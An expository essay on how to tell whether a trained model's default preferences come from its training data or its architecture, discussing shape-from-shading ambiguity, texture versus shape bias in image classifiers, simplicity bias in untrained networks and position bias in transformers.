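# Telling priors learned from data apart from priors imposed by architecture in trained models

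## What a trained model's prior is and where it can come from

A trained model's prior is the answer it tends to give when its input allows more than one. For example, a picture of a grey disc that is dark along the top and bright along the bottom could show a dent lit from above or a bump lit from below. In *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) gave similarly ambiguous images to several programs that reconstruct a surface from a single picture. Two of the programs, Marigold and Wonder3D, both built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to reconstruct the shape that fits light coming from above.

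The models may have learned this preference from their training photographs, most of which presumably show things lit from above, since the sun and ceiling lamps are overhead. The preference could instead come from the way the networks are built, in which case it would appear whatever pictures they were trained on. Adding pictures with light from other directions should weaken a learned preference, but it may do very little if the preference comes from the architecture, and a developer would then have to change the network's design.

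Han and colleagues partly answered this by training a much smaller model of their own twice on the same shapes. One version saw images lit from above and from below equally often, while the other saw 80% of its images lit from above. They then drew 50 reconstructions from each version for an image that looks like a dent under overhead light. The first version split fairly evenly between dent and bump, and the second produced dents more often. So data can create the preference, at least in that network, but it is less clear whether data created it in Marigold and Wonder3D. A third program, Depth Anything, interpreted some of the same pictures the opposite way, even though the 62 million images it was trained on presumably also show a world lit from above.

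### Training, weights and architecture

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write one step of training in essentially this form:

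w ← w − η∇R(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, R(w) for the average error on the training examples, and η for the size of the step. The gradient ∇R(w) points in the direction in which error grows fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights reduces the error slightly. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats this step many times.

The architecture stays fixed during training. It includes the layers, the connections between them, the activation function and, in a transformer (the design behind most current language models), the attention pattern, which determines what other parts of the input each position can draw on. Some of these choices amount to assumptions about the data, which the designers make before training begins. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an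 image, so it detects the same features everywhere.

Developers usually train language models in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text across a very large corpus. Post-training comes later, uses far less data, and shapes how the model answers.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The word "bias" can mislead here because it suggests error or unfairness. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) treat bias as a departure from some relevant symmetry, as in a biased coin, which may be good or bad depending on the case. The machine-learning sense goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples (quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 survey). Mitchell also argued that a learner with no bias cannot generalise.

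*Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of 16 objects, one for every combination of two colours, two shapes, two sizes and two patterns. Suppose a learner is given the correct label, yes or no, for ten of them. The other six can be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways, all consistent with the ten examples. For any one of the six, 32 of those labellings give yes and 32 give no, so a learner that relies only on agreement with the data can do no better than guess. Labelling a few more objects would not help it predict the rest.

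When several rules fit the training data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one a learner prefers. Anything that does this, such as a preference for rules that mention only one feature, is an inductive bias. Arbel and colleagues illustrate it with linear regression, which assumes that a straight line relates input to output, and nearest-neighbour regression, which assumes that an input's output resembles those of the closest training points. Trained on the same data, the two methods can make different predictions in regions with no training points.

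### Two things that go by the name of prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing any observations. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) applies this idea to networks and treats inductive biases as assumptions about the desired function that precede all data. "Prior" can also mean a trained model's default for a new picture, which precedes the evidence in that picture but includes whatever the model learned in training. Marigold's preference for overhead light is a prior in this second sense, whichever explanation of it is right. Anyone who takes "the model has a prior for overhead light" in the first sense is assuming that the preference was built into the network. It is safer to call the first an inductive bias and the second a default preference.

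The line between learned and built-in priors also depends on which stage of training one treats as the start. Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, note that an inductive bias can come from inherent properties of a model or from its previous training. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths choose a prior, train it into a network's weights, and then have the network learn a language. The prior is present when the language task begins, but it comes from earlier training.

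Pretraining also instills a prior, though no one chooses it. Everything a model brings from pretraining is a starting bias for post-training, but much of it may have been learned from the corpus. Petty and Frank note in *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) that large transformers learn from such vast datasets that one can conclude little about their inductive bias from how they behave afterwards.

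### The definition as a counterfactual

A working definition therefore has to consider how a model's preference would change if its training data or architecture were different. Let B(A, D) be the preference measured in a model with architecture A and training data D, averaged over several training runs with everything else about training held fixed. Let D′ be data that differ from D in the relevant evidence, and let A′ be a different architecture.

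A preference is data-inherited if B(A, D′) differs from B(A, D) in the direction that the new evidence points. The direction matters because almost any change to a corpus will change a network somewhat. A preference is architecture-imposed if B(A, D′) stays close to B(A, D) while B(A′, D) does not. Both tests need a D′ that differs from D in its evidence for the preference. Replacing one collection of overhead-lit photographs with another, for example, would leave the preference unchanged whether it came from the data or the architecture. Some preferences fit neither category, because they can change with both data and architecture, or depend on a particular pairing of the two (an interaction).

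Language models often retrieve information worse from the middle of a long input than from its ends, a pattern called "lost in the middle". In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small attention networks on sequences of eight labelled items followed by a query item. The network had to find the query's label by matching it to one of the eight. In the first experiments the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, so nothing in D favoured any position. To measure B, they tested pairs of sequences in which two positions held identical items and only the position of the correct label changed. The networks favoured early positions more strongly as Wu and colleagues added layers, so changing A changed B while D stayed fixed.

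The cause they propose is the causal mask, the rule that each token (a word or piece of a word) can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. From the second layer on, those earlier tokens are themselves mixtures of what came before them. The first token gets into every mixture, and its share grows with each layer. A decay mask, which penalises distance, pulls the other way. For a token x places back, after t layers and with decay strength m, Wu and colleagues show that the cumulative weight grows like

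C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) reflects the number of routes through the layers from the token x positions back, so it rises with distance. The exponential factor is the penalty and falls with distance. Their product peaks at roughly x* = t/(e^m − 1), a formula that includes no property of a corpus. With m = 0.5, the peak is about 3 tokens back for t = 2 and about 15 for t = 10.

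Wu and colleagues then skewed the data so that the query always matched either the first item or the last. Networks with a positional encoding, an added signal that marks each token's place, learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. Networks with a causal mask and no such encoding learned to favour only the first position, which their architecture already favoured. Wu and colleagues did not see the dip in the middle with neutral data or with the other skews they tried, so they infer that data play a part in it.

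Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute more of the effect to the architecture. Their theory includes residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, and it yields broad, often U-shaped profiles of influence without reference to training data. The two results are compatible because one concerns retrieval accuracy in small trained networks and the other concerns a theoretical measure of influence. But they don't establish how much of the dip in a large language model comes from each source.

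### Sources that are neither data nor architecture

"Everything else held fixed" includes the training objective, the quantity that training minimises. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule about grammatical structure and a rule about word order. Networks trained to predict every word, including those in the input sentence, followed the structural rule on about 75% of the test items that distinguished the two rules. For networks of the same kind whose error counted only the output words, the best average at any size tried was 60%. On two other tasks, though, some sizes of these output-only networks did as well as networks trained to predict every word, so the effect of the objective is not uniform.

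The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, can also affect which solution a network learns, because the error surface has many low points and different optimisers take different paths across it. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) started identical small networks from the same weights and trained them on three image tasks in turn. The optimiser Shampoo produced more compact internal representations and less forgetting of earlier tasks than two common optimisers, SGD and AdamW. These are properties of the solution rather than default preferences, and Pascanu and colleagues offer their examples more as thought experiments than as firm results. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026) cites many studies in which the choice of optimiser also changed how models generalise.

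Initial weights may be the most underrated source of a trained model's prior. Bencomo and colleagues used meta-learning, which tunes a network's starting weights over many practice tasks so that the network learns new tasks quickly. They compared four architectures on yes-or-no rules about the 16 objects, shown as images. With ten labelled examples and random starting weights, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 84.2% depending on the architecture. With meta-learned weights it ranged from 93.5% to 94.6%, so most of the difference between architectures disappeared. But a large difference remained on handwritten characters, where a meta-trained convolutional network reached 95% and a meta-trained LSTM, which processes its input in sequence, reached only 26%.

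Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples, is hard to categorize because it changes what the network receives but not the collected data. Han and colleagues added a flipped copy of each suitable surface patch, turning bumps into dents and dents into bumps. Without the flipped copies, the training patches were mostly bumps, and on several test images the model's answers were further from an even split between the two readings. For an image of four circles, the distance from an even split was 33.8 without the flipped copies and 12.6 with them.

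The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, has its own effect on a language model's prior. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates that, in models with 850 million weights, a word's characters would be about 2.7 times less probable if the word were not a single token in the vocabulary. The text and the design of the layers are the same in both cases.

Chance accounts for some of the rest, so a preference found in one trained model may be an accident of that training run. Each run has a seed, a number that fixes its random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In the question-forming experiment, models trained with some seeds used the structural rule perfectly while others fell well short, even though the data, objective and architecture were the same. Wilson and Frank trained 100 transformers on the same four examples, varying only the random starting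 state, and 79 of them followed a single counting rule on every test item.

Ruling out one set of training data as the source of a prior does not show that the architecture imposed it. Suppose a developer rebalances the lighting in the pictures used to adapt Stable Diffusion into Marigold, and the model still prefers overhead light. The preference might come from the network's design, the objective, or the weights inherited from Stable Diffusion, in which case it came from the data used to train Stable Diffusion. To show that the architecture is responsible, someone has to change it, keep everything else the same, and see the preference change. This is rarely practical with a large pretrained model, but Pascanu and colleagues point out that a developer can still change the algorithm used for further training.

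## Measuring the preference before asking about its origin

To test where a preference comes from, we compare B(A, D), a numerical measure of the preference in a model with architecture A and data D, with its value after changing only A or only D. Any fault in the measure carries over into the comparison. If two measures disagree about whether a preference changed, they will also disagree about where it came from, as happened in the dispute over whether image classifiers classify images by texture or by shape.

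### The cue-conflict test

A photograph of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a correct answer does not reveal which one a classifier used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, removed the texture by showing silhouettes and line drawings to convolutional networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks recognised far fewer of these images than people did. But their training had included no line drawings, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar rather than because they needed texture.

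The cue-conflict test keeps both shape and texture in an image but makes them indicate different categories. A style-transfer program redraws a photograph of one object, such as a cat, with the surface pattern of another, such as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures. They used only source photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly, so each network could recognise both cues separately. The networks and ten people assigned each image to one category.

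An answer counts as a shape decision if it names the object that supplied the shape, and as a texture decision if it names the one that supplied the texture. All other answers are left out. With n_s shape decisions and n_t texture decisions,

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Shape and texture come from the same category in 80 of the 1,280 images, which leaves 1,200 for scoring. Suppose a network assigns 150 of these to their shape category, 450 to their texture category and 600 to some other category. Its shape bias is 150/(150 + 450) = 25%, which is below 50%, so researchers would call it texture-biased.

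A second network with 30 shape decisions and 90 texture decisions would also score 25%, although it recognised one of the cues in only a tenth of the images. If the first network lost 300 of its texture decisions and gained no shape decisions, its score would double to 50%. A higher shape bias therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has become better at using shape.

### From a result about ImageNet to a trait of convolutional networks

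People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that matched either cue. AlexNet chose it in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. All four networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so these figures are compatible with a preference that came from either the architecture or the training data.

Many readers took the texture bias to be a trait of convolutional networks. This is a natural guess, because a convolutional layer responds to small local patterns, and texture consists of those. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) write in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the idea of an inherent texture bias has shaped much of the later discussion.

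Geirhos and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They redrew every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A new ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, against 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. They also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the redrawn ones. A network can apparently do fairly well on ImageNet using local detail, with little need to learn shape.

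This means the preference was learned from the data. But texture was useless in the new data, so the experiment doesn't show whether ResNet-50 would prefer texture if both cues predicted the label equally well.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained networks on images with both cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. Their cleanest case was the Navon figure, a large letter made of small copies of another letter, where "shape" and "texture" differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. A BagNet limited to 17 × 17 pixel patches did better on the small letters. So an architecture can impose a preference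 for texture if it keeps a network from relating distant parts of an image, but ordinary CNNs don't have this limit.

They then trained networks on ImageNet and varied the augmentation. Developers usually crop each training photograph at random, keeping anywhere from 8% to 100% of its area, and enlarge the crop to full size. A crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and hardly any outline, but its label is still "dog". When Hermann and colleagues used centre crops instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried:

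| Network | Random crops | Centre crops |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% |

Changing the appearance of the photographs also raised ResNet-50's shape bias. With random crops kept, the bias rose from 19.5% to 25.8% with colour distortion alone, 25.2% with blur alone, and 30.7% with noise alone. Rotating the pictures by quarter turns had practically no effect. Combining colour distortion, blur and noise raised the bias to 36.1%, and also requiring each crop to cover at least 64% of the photograph raised it to 48.7%. Applying the changes more often then raised it to 55.2%, and training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Over these steps, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

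The training objective had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 trained to predict how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on the usual labels. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, reached 37.0%. But a network trained on the usual labels with SimCLR's augmentations reached 40.4%, so the augmentations probably account for SimCLR's higher score.

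The problem with the ratio also occurs in these results. The rotation-trained ResNet-50 and the label-trained one named the correct shape almost equally often, on 14.2% and 13.5% of the images. Their scores differ mainly because the rotation-trained model named the correct texture on 29.8% of the images, compared with 48.2% for the label-trained model.

Architecture also affected shape bias, but no design that Hermann and colleagues tried produced a shape-biased network under standard training. A convolutional ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%. Replacing all its convolutional layers with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, lowered this to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system ranged from 14.9% to 36.7%. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data were the most important factor.

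### Whether augmentation counts as data

That conclusion depends on counting augmentation as part of the data, even though ImageNet's stored photographs were the same in every run. It makes more sense to define D as the images the network receives, since only those can affect its weights. Random cropping makes an object's outline a less reliable guide to its label, much as a different set of photographs might.

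If augmentation counts as part of the training data, two networks "trained on ImageNet" may have had different training data. Comparing a recent architecture with an older one, each trained with its usual augmentations, therefore changes both architecture and data. The stored photographs still matter, though, because ResNet-50 relied on texture in most of its decisions even with centre crops.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

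Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict images. The borrowed textures carry colour and pieces of outline, and they fill the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. The human participants also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

They therefore measured how much accuracy a model loses when one feature is weakened in an otherwise normal photograph. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and some of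 the networks kept.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

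The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mostly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture.

I would put less weight on that comparison than on the others in the table, because the two treatments differ in strength.

 

Their own checks, at nearly the same settings, found that smoothing left about 52% of the measured texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the measured shape. A network could therefore depend equally on both cues and still lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Comparisons within a column are safer, since each column uses the same treatment for every model. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about 2%, so the network still depended on texture more than people did.

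The two ResNet-50 rows are the most direct evidence of where the preference comes from. Both models have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. Modern training, with stronger augmentation, more regularisation and a longer schedule, still raised the figure for the 6 × 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8%, close to the vision transformer's 63.6%. Some of the gain may come from practice, because augmentations that blank out parts of a picture resemble the shuffle. EfficientNet stayed at 24.0%, and Burgert and colleagues accept that architecture may still play a part.

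They also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial photographs depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. The architecture was the same throughout, so these differences come from the images and the tasks.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, found a large role for texture in the classification of unaltered photographs. They labelled the texture in each ImageNet photograph by matching the model's output for it to the model's outputs for images of pure texture. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the texture most typical of their category and photographs with other textures. This method probably exaggerates the effect, because a photograph that the model mistakes for a honeycomb will tend to be labelled with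 a texture associated with honeycombs, whatever it shows. The labels are still informative, since people choosing among four textures agreed with them 61% of the time, against 25% by chance.

### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Training seems to matter more than architecture in determining whether a vision transformer favours shape. The architecture might be expected to favour shape because it divides an image into patches and uses attention to relate them, even when they are far apart. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, which happens by chance less than 2% of the time.

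A ViT-B/16 trained on ordinary labels recognised both images in 23.6% of pairs. SigLIP, which uses the same type of transformer but learns by matching images to text, recognised both in 77.8%, although the two models were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The architecture is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The training data and the objective both differed, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

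In Burgert and colleagues' tests, vision-language training also brought models closer to people, and CLIP, which is trained on images and text, came closest. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly reports that standard image encoders relied mainly on texture on a new cue-conflict set, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape.

A model that shifts towards shape may still perceive shapes poorly. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models were well below human level on both shape and texture. The models recognised the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes, while people were nearly perfect on both kinds of shape.

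Architecture still has an effect, but the direction of that effect can depend on the measure. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared architectures under fixed training strategies, using a new benchmark with separate images for shape and texture. On this benchmark, Swin, a transformer that applies attention within shifting local windows, was more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer. But on the cue-conflict test, Swin appeared to have a weaker preference for shape.

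### Making the measurement reliable

Researchers can address that kind of disagreement by using more than one measure and stating what each one captures. The cue-conflict test measures which cue a model follows when the two conflict, suppression measures how much a model depends on a cue, and the anagrams measure whether it can use the arrangement of parts at all. The effect of adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause errors, depended on the measure. It raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test, but it had no significant effect on preference in Kim and colleagues' benchmark and did not improve Doshi and colleagues' anagram score.

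Reporting each cue separately also avoids the problem with the ratio. Kim and colleagues do this by ranking all of a model's possible answers and averaging 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct one. A correct answer scores 1/2 if it is ranked second and 1/100 if it is ranked hundredth. They defend their benchmark partly by showing that it measures a stronger shape preference in models trained with methods meant to encourage one. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on those methods working as intended.

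Researchers should also check that a model can recognise the test images. In Kim and colleagues' study, people identified the shape in 78% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 42%. Convolutional networks choosing from all their labels averaged 4% for shape and 21% for texture. With a smaller set of labels, the averages rose to 20% and 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives the same networks, on the same images, a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

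Unfamiliar images are a particular risk. When Doshi and colleagues removed the borrowed texture from the background of cue-conflict images, ordinary networks' shape bias rose about as much as it does after training on stylised pictures. That training barely improved the anagram score. Some of the rise from 22% to 81% may therefore reflect a network learning to ignore painted textures, with little improvement in how it handles whole shapes. Kim and colleagues' shape images, white outlines on black, are also unlike photographs, but networks recognised them far more often than the shapes in cue-conflict images.

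A difference between two models means little unless we know how much results vary across seeds. Published shape-bias figures for AlexNet include 42.9% for one implementation and 25.3% for another, and Hermann and colleagues obtained 26.9% and 28.2% with two other versions. These implementations differ in software, image preparation and training settings, so the range does not isolate the effect of the seed, but it is much wider than some of the differences researchers want to explain.

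In the comparison of attention with convolution, the two networks scored 20.2% and 23.2%, each on roughly 750 shape or texture decisions. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance even without variation between training runs. More test images would reduce the standard error, but accounting for variation between runs requires training each version several times. The result is good evidence against a large effect of replacing convolution with attention, but it doesn't show whether there is a small one.

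## Testing the network before any training

An untrained network has an architecture and random weights but has seen no data, so any preference it shows cannot come from data. Testing the network before training is therefore an easy first way to check where a preference comes from, because it doesn't require building a second dataset or training a second model.

Random weights give every untrained network some accidental preferences, so researchers draw many sets of weights and look for a preference that most of the resulting networks share. The size of the starting weights can also affect the result, so to attribute the preference to the architecture, researchers have to change the architecture while drawing the weights in the same way.

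The preference must also be one that an untrained network can have. A ResNet-50 with random weights recognises neither cats nor elephants, so measuring its shape bias before training is meaningless. But one can measure how complicated an untrained network's output is, how strongly each part of the input affects that output, or how the network's units respond to edges at different angles. Measurements of complexity show that many common architectures favour simple functions before training. Measurements of influence are relevant to why language models neglect the middle of a long input.

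### From random weights to simple functions

A network with fixed weights is a function, since it gives every input an output. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from weights to functions:

θ ↦ f_θ

Here θ stands for all the weights and f_θ for the function they produce. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function. If someone draws θ at random, the probability P(f) of getting a function f is the share of draws that produce it, and this share can differ enormously between functions.

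One experiment used an untrained network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 2⁷ = 128 input patterns, and so 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network can express almost all of them. If they were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the network's parameters would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. Instead, some functions appeared repeatedly, and a function's probability was roughly proportional to one over its frequency rank. By that fit, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws.

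The common functions were also simple. To score simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and measured how well a compression method, Lempel-Ziv, could shorten it. A string of zeros compresses very well, and a patternless string hardly at all. A result from algorithmic information theory predicts an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

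where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Each additional 1/a units of complexity halves the limit. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this simplicity bias is the main reason why networks generalise, since most regularities in real data are fairly simple. When they trained the same small network on complex target functions, it generalised badly.

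The limit gives the direction of a bias only if there is one, as Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They prove that a bias exists in a very simple case, a perceptron that answers yes when a weighted sum of its n yes-or-no inputs is above zero. With random weights, the number of input patterns that get a yes is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

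The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. For any given sizes, the 2ⁿ combinations of signs are equally likely and each gives a different t, so with seven inputs each value of t has a probability of 1/128. Only the function that always answers no has t = 0, so its probability is 1/128. Seven functions have t = 1, so on average each has a probability of 1/896. The perceptron can produce far more functions with t near the middle of the range, so each of those is much less likely. A function that nearly always gives the same answer also has a short description, because listing the exceptions is enough. Mingard and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, adding layers of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, strengthens the bias towards such lopsided functions.

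### Which parts of the architecture matter

These results concern small networks with yes-or-no outputs, and they don't show which design choices produce the bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared untrained networks with a wider range of architectures. They sampled the weights from a uniform distribution and evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs. For a network with two inputs and one output, the results form a greyscale picture in which a simple function looks like a smooth gradient.

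They scored the complexity of each function in three ways. For the Fourier score, they broke the picture down into waves and took the average frequency:

C = Σ k·c_k / Σ c_k

Here c_k is the size of the component with frequency k. Suppose a function has a component of size 9 at frequency 1 and one of size 1 at frequency 10. Its score is (9 + 10)/10 = 1.9. Swapping the two sizes raises the score to 9.1. The polynomial score works the same way, with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves. The compressibility score is the size of the dictionary that the Lempel-Ziv method builds while compressing the outputs. The scores agreed closely across the sampled networks.

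Almost all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, and adding layers or enlarging the weights made little difference. These networks can represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that are very unlikely to be drawn at random. The complexity of networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, however, rose steeply with depth and weight size, so simplicity bias is not a property of neural networks in general.

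Other components also shift the complexity:

- Residual connections kept complexity very low with every activation function and at any depth, because they let the signal bypass the nonlinear functions that would otherwise pile up from layer to layer.
- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed nearly all the effect of the size of the weights.
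- Multiplying internal values by one another, as gating and attention do, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.
- Width, the number of units in a layer, had no effect.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies, so random weights give a function that looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the network is useless in practice because it doesn't generalise, which is what Mitchell argued about learners without bias.

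Transformers combine components that favor simple outputs with others that favor complex ones, so their overall bias is hard to guess. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens with an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, using new random weights for each sequence and always taking the most likely next token. The average complexity was fairly low. Always taking the most likely token may itself encourage repetition, so comparisons between versions of the model are more informative than this average. Replacing GPT-2's activation function with ReLU lowered the complexity, and replacing it with tanh or sine raised it, much as in the smaller networks.

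### From untrained to trained networks

Preferences before training matter mainly if they predict preferences afterwards. In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits beside a coloured band. Both the digit and the colour predicted the label, a number between 0 and 1. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant and tested which cue the trained network had learned. Increasing this constant raises a tanh network's complexity before training. With small constants the network mostly used the colour, the simpler cue, while with intermediate constants it learned the digits more easily. The training pictures were the same throughout, so the change came from the network's design.

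Teney and colleagues tested whether a trained network stays close to the function it starts with. They took an architecture biased toward simple functions and started it from weights that produced a complex one. Training still did not lead to a complex solution. They conclude that the architecture makes simple functions common both among random networks and among trained ones, and that the first does not cause the second. If so, an untrained network is informative mainly as a sample of the functions its architecture makes likely.

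A preference for simplicity is not always useful. The same experiments included three versions of a task whose label depended on the remainder after dividing a sum by some number. The label changes more rapidly when the divisor is smaller. A ReLU network could fit the training examples in all three versions, but it generalised only on the one with the slowest changes. Some networks with other activation functions generalised on all three once the researchers had tuned the constant.

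Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such mismatches in more than 20 datasets by learning the activation function from data. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. They represented the function as about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could be smooth, jagged or periodic.

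For image classification, learned activation functions brought almost no gain. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smooth variant that many current networks use. This suggests that researchers had already found, by trial and error, an activation function that suits these tasks. So even a bias present before training may come partly from data, indirectly, because people chose the architecture for its performance on real datasets.

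Learned activation functions gave clear gains on other tasks. When the task was to predict a digit's value as a number instead of choosing a category, networks with learned activation functions did better than ReLU networks, and their functions were more complex. On 16 tabular datasets, where small changes in an input can alter the answer abruptly, learned activations closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees. On modular addition, a network with a learned activation converged about ten times as fast as a ReLU network.

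They also trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, both of which predicted the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation function learned to reduce this reliance made the network use the photograph more. The activation function can therefore weaken the preference for simple features, but with enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the simpler digit.

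### Why a transformer may neglect the middle from the start

The second case is the weaker retrieval of information from the middle of a long input. Before training, attention is close to a plain average. A transformer computes a score for each pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With random parameters, the scores are all near zero, so the weights are nearly equal. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the token at position i gives each of them a weight of about 1/i.

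Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives a position bias from this averaging. The smallest useful example has three tokens, with values x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two layers of attention. After the first layer the three positions hold

x₁,  (x₁ + x₂)/2,  (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3

In the second layer, the last position takes the average of these three:

(11x₁ + 5x₂ + 2x₃)/18

So the first token has an influence of 11/18 on the last position, the second 5/18, and the third 2/18. The first token counts most because it is in all three averages, while the third is in only one.

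Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added to a network made only of causal attention. After t layers, the token at position j has a share of at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are positive constants below 1. This happens because softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so some influence flows back towards the start in every layer. Letting each token see only a fixed number of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can see a prefix of several tokens, the influence settles on the whole prefix.

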